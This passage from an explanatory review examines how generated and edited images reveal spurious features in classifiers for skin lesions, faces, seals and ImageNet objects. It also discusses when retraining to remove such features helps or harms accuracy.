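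Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier. The classifiers usually treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was ModelDerm, which rated darker lesions as more benign in dermatoscope pictures, a type absent from its training data. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. DeepDerm rated pinker pictures as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant.

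DeGrave and colleagues checked the result for pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs directly, without a GAN. The classifiers' scores moved in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This confirms that colour matters, but the tools available then could not isolate most other attributes in the same way. How often the dermatologists noticed an attribute is also a poor measure of its effect, because a barely visible change can change a score a lot.

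Some of the pairs explained errors. Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment. The dermatologists on the team said they would have taken a tissue sample of it, so this was a reasonable mistake. In another false alarm, Scanoma responded partly to a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin, which is much harder to justify. ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the version it classified correctly had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. All three changed at once, so the edit does not show which changes were needed to correct the error.

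The malignant versions also often had darker surrounding skin, especially for a classifier trained only on light skin. The GAN could not separate skin tone from lighting, and the two call for different remedies. A developer could correct the lighting in software, but a dependence on skin tone would probably require more training photographs of dark skin. (Abid and colleagues' skin-type result leaves a similar question open.)

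### Faces that differ in one attribute

Balakrishnan and colleagues generated the faces for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* because nobody can photograph the same person with two natural skin tones. Comparisons of these matched faces suggested that hair length and other attributes, but not skin colour, caused errors in gender classification.

People first rated 5,000 faces generated by StyleGAN2, and the researchers used the ratings to find a direction in the GAN's internal numbers for each attribute. The directions overlapped, so shortening a person's hair also made the face look more masculine. To correct this, they subtracted the part of each direction that coincided with the others. For hair and gender alone, the corrected direction would be

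$$\tilde n_{hair}=n_{hair}-\frac{n_{hair}\cdot n_{gender}}{\lVert n_{gender}\rVert^2}\,n_{gender}$$

Moving along $\tilde n_{hair}$ changes the hair but leaves the estimate of gender where it was.

They then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. People also rated these faces, and the researchers used the ratings, rather than the generator's settings, as ground truth. After they removed unrealistic, ambiguous and children's faces, 5,335 remained.

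The two classifiers in the experiment made the most errors on dark-skinned women when tested on photographs of members of parliament, as commercial systems had before. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women with short hair, while skin tone had no consistent effect. Skin tone appeared to matter in the photographs because they included almost no light-skinned women with short hair.

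Suppose, for example, that a classifier misclassifies 10% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 60% of the dark-skinned women and 5% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rate will be 6.8% for dark-skinned women and 2.4% for light-skinned women, so skin tone will seem to matter even though it has no effect of its own.

The classifiers still make more errors on photographs of dark-skinned women, which is unfair to them whatever the cause. But the cause affects the choice of remedy. The results from the photographs suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training data, while those from the generated faces suggest adding short-haired women of every skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not change the classifiers, so their experiment does not show which would work better. They also found that earrings, which people had not rated,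 may have affected the results. The approach has since spread to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) tested three public models on 48,000 pairs of generated faces.

### Seals and their surroundings

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. The detector marks each object it finds and gives it a confidence score. The researchers wanted to know whether it recognised the seals themselves or the ice and water around them.

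They took 44 test photographs in which the detector had found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, outlined the seals automatically and had Stable Diffusion fill the outlines with ice or water. In 36 of the 44, the detector no longer found any seals. They then pasted the original seals into 15 other settings, including deserts, offices and cities. Detection failed in only 42 of these 660 pictures, most of them with beach, rocky or winter backgrounds. The two tests suggest that the detector relies on the seals, as it should.

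The paper reports an average confidence of 0.108 for the eight photographs that still had detections, which is impossible if only scores of at least 0.40 count as detections. The number does fit an average over all 44 photographs, with the 36 without detections counted as zero. In that case, the average for the remaining eight was about 0.59, not far below the original 0.696.

Some of the remaining detections may be seals that were not removed because they had scored just below 0.40. In some photographs, removing one seal raised the confidence for a neighbouring seal, which could have pushed its score over the threshold. The detector may also have responded to leftover parts of a seal or to the inpainting. Filling a similar patch of empty ice next to a seal would show whether inpainting alone can raise that seal's score.

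The researchers also tried to replace the seals with boats. Stable Diffusion drew a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector still found a seal in ten of those. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals, and they recommend adding boats to the training data. The boats may instead have kept the seals' outlines, because Stable Diffusion had to fit them into seal-shaped holes. Photographs of real boats would be a better test and safer to train on.

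### From a ranked list to a retrained classifier

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, go on to repair the classifier. Their method is called DiDAE, short for Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders. In their ImageNet experiments, it starts from CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers *z*, and a published sparse autoencoder, which breaks that list down into 6,144 directions. Ideally, each direction stands for one visual property. An edit changes the amount of one property from $c_k$ to $c_k'$:

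$$z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the direction for property *k*. A generative model then redraws the picture from the new numbers $z'$. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the classifier on a set of images and fit a simple formula that predicts its scores from the amounts of the 6,144 properties. The fitting method gives most properties a weight of zero, and the rest become candidates.
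2. For each image and candidate, move the amount to the highest or lowest value seen in real images, whichever pushes the score towards the other class.
3. Use the formula to predict whether this will change the label, and skip the edit if it will not.
4. Draw the edited picture and run the real classifier on it.
5. Count a "verified flip" if the label changes and CLIP confirms that the amount has moved in the intended direction.
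6. Rank the directions by their verified flips. A person, or an unbiased classifier acting as a substitute, then decides which directions are spurious.
7. Add edited pictures for the spurious directions to the training set with their original labels, and train the classifier further.

Generating the images changes the ranking considerably. In a test with fireboats and lifeboats, the formula predicted 309 label changes for a direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", but only four passed the checks. For water jets, 92 of 444 predicted changes passed.

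Bender and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs. The most active direction in these photographs is "trains", which does not explain how the classifier tells the two apart. DiDAE ranked a direction called "bin" first, followed by "tracks" and "graffiti". The "bin" direction changed the body of the car, so it was a core feature despite its name. *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, but the "tracks" direction was a new finding, with 40 verified flips.

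The name "tracks" was misleading too. The edited pictures showed a central view down a track, often with no car, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. Someone who trusted the name might have removed the rails from under a train seen from the side and wrongly concluded that the classifier had no problem with tracks.

One round of retraining raised the average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is the plain average of the accuracies for four groups: freight cars with and without tracks, and passenger cars with and without tracks. Bender and colleagues also report the share of the remaining error that the repair removed:

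$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{new accuracy}-\text{old accuracy}}{100-\text{old accuracy}}\times 100$$

The gain was 21.6%, but it is based on very few pictures. The original classifier was wrong on only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Each group counts for a quarter of the average, so correcting that freight car would add 0.9 percentage points and correcting that passenger car would add 1.5. Both are larger than the reported improvement of 0.8, so the result is weak evidence that the tracks had been causing errors.

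Another problem is that many of the edits rebuilt the whole scene. If a passenger car disappeared from a picture that kept the label "passenger car", the retraining may have taught the classifier to give empty tracks a different wrong label. The paper's first author, who knew what the method was supposed to find, decided which directions were spurious.

The fireboat test is more convincing. Here the researchers created the dependence themselves by keeping only training photographs of fireboats with water jets and lifeboats without them. DiDAE ranked the water jet first. Retraining on this and two other directions that the researchers considered spurious raised the average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, and from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. The larger gain on photographs without a jet fits the explanation, since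 a classifier that relies on water jets should have trouble with fireboats that are not spraying water.

The contrast is smaller in relative terms. The repair removed about 71% of the errors on photographs without a jet and about 42% of those on photographs with one, where there were few to correct.

Deleting a spurious direction from the classifier's input is simpler than retraining on edited pictures, but it worked less well. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with gender, deletion produced a gain of 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for retraining. Bender and colleagues think this is because the same information is spread over several directions, so deleting one leaves the others.

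### When removing a spurious attribute does harm

Even complete removal can make a classifier worse. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2021) proved that, in linear models with more features than training examples, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even if the feature is equally common in every class. They also proved that removal can lower accuracy for some groups while raising it for others. They found similar effects in neural networks trained on celebrity photographs and on online comments.

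A small example of the kind they analyse shows why. Suppose that the correct score for an image is 2*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are core attributes, and that a spurious attribute *s* always equals *a* + 2*b* − 2*c*. The only training image has *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, so *s* is 1 and the correct score is 2. Many combinations of weights fit this image, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. If the model can use *s*, it gives *a* and *s* a weight of 1 each, whereas without *s* it gives *a* a weight of 2.

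| New image | Correct score | Prediction with *s* | Prediction without *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *b* is 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only *c* is 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The training image contained no information about *b* or *c*, so the model had to use *s* as a substitute, which worked for *b* but not for *c*. Removing *s* therefore worsens the prediction for the first image and improves it for the second.

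The rise in the average from 96.4% to 97.2% for railway cars could hide such a loss in one of the four groups, so a developer should check each group separately before using the repaired classifier. Khani and Liang also propose a remedy that needs unlabelled data. The original model labels these data, and a new model without the spurious feature learns from them. In their experiments, this removed the feature without lowering overall accuracy.

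### Repair as a test of an explanation

A successful repair is stronger evidence for an explanation than a changed score, mainly because researchers can measure it on unedited photographs. When editing a photograph of a husky lowers its "wolf" score, traces left by the editing may be the cause. If retraining the classifier to ignore snow reduces its errors on new, unedited photographs of huskies on snow, editing traces in the test photographs cannot explain the improvement.

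After Luo and colleagues retrained a classifier, their edits had almost no effect on it, but it performed hardly any better on ordinary photographs. The edited attributes had therefore probably caused few of its errors on those photographs.

Repairs can also help decide between explanations. For the gender classifiers, a developer could retrain one copy with more short-haired women, keeping the mix of skin tones the same, and another with more dark-skinned women, keeping the mix of hair lengths the same. If hair length is the cause, the first copy should improve more than the second on short-haired women of every skin tone. Adding short-haired, dark-skinned women would probably help under either explanation, so an improvement would not distinguish between them.

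However, retraining can improve a classifier for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since extra pictures and training may help regardless of what the pictures show. A developer can check this by retraining another copy of the classifier on the same number of control edits. If that copy improves just as much, the repair does not support the explanation. The comparison with deletion in DiDAE does not provide this check, because it tests another way of using the same explanation.

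A failed repair does not show that an explanation was wrong either. The edited pictures may have been poor, the classifier may have started relying on another shortcut, or it may have lost information it needed, as in Khani and Liang's example.

A repair also does not establish what caused a particular error because, as with ROAR, the retrained classifier is not the one that made the error. The evidence that snow caused the error is much stronger if the original classifier also classifies the photograph correctly once the snow is removed, and still misclassifies it after a control edit.
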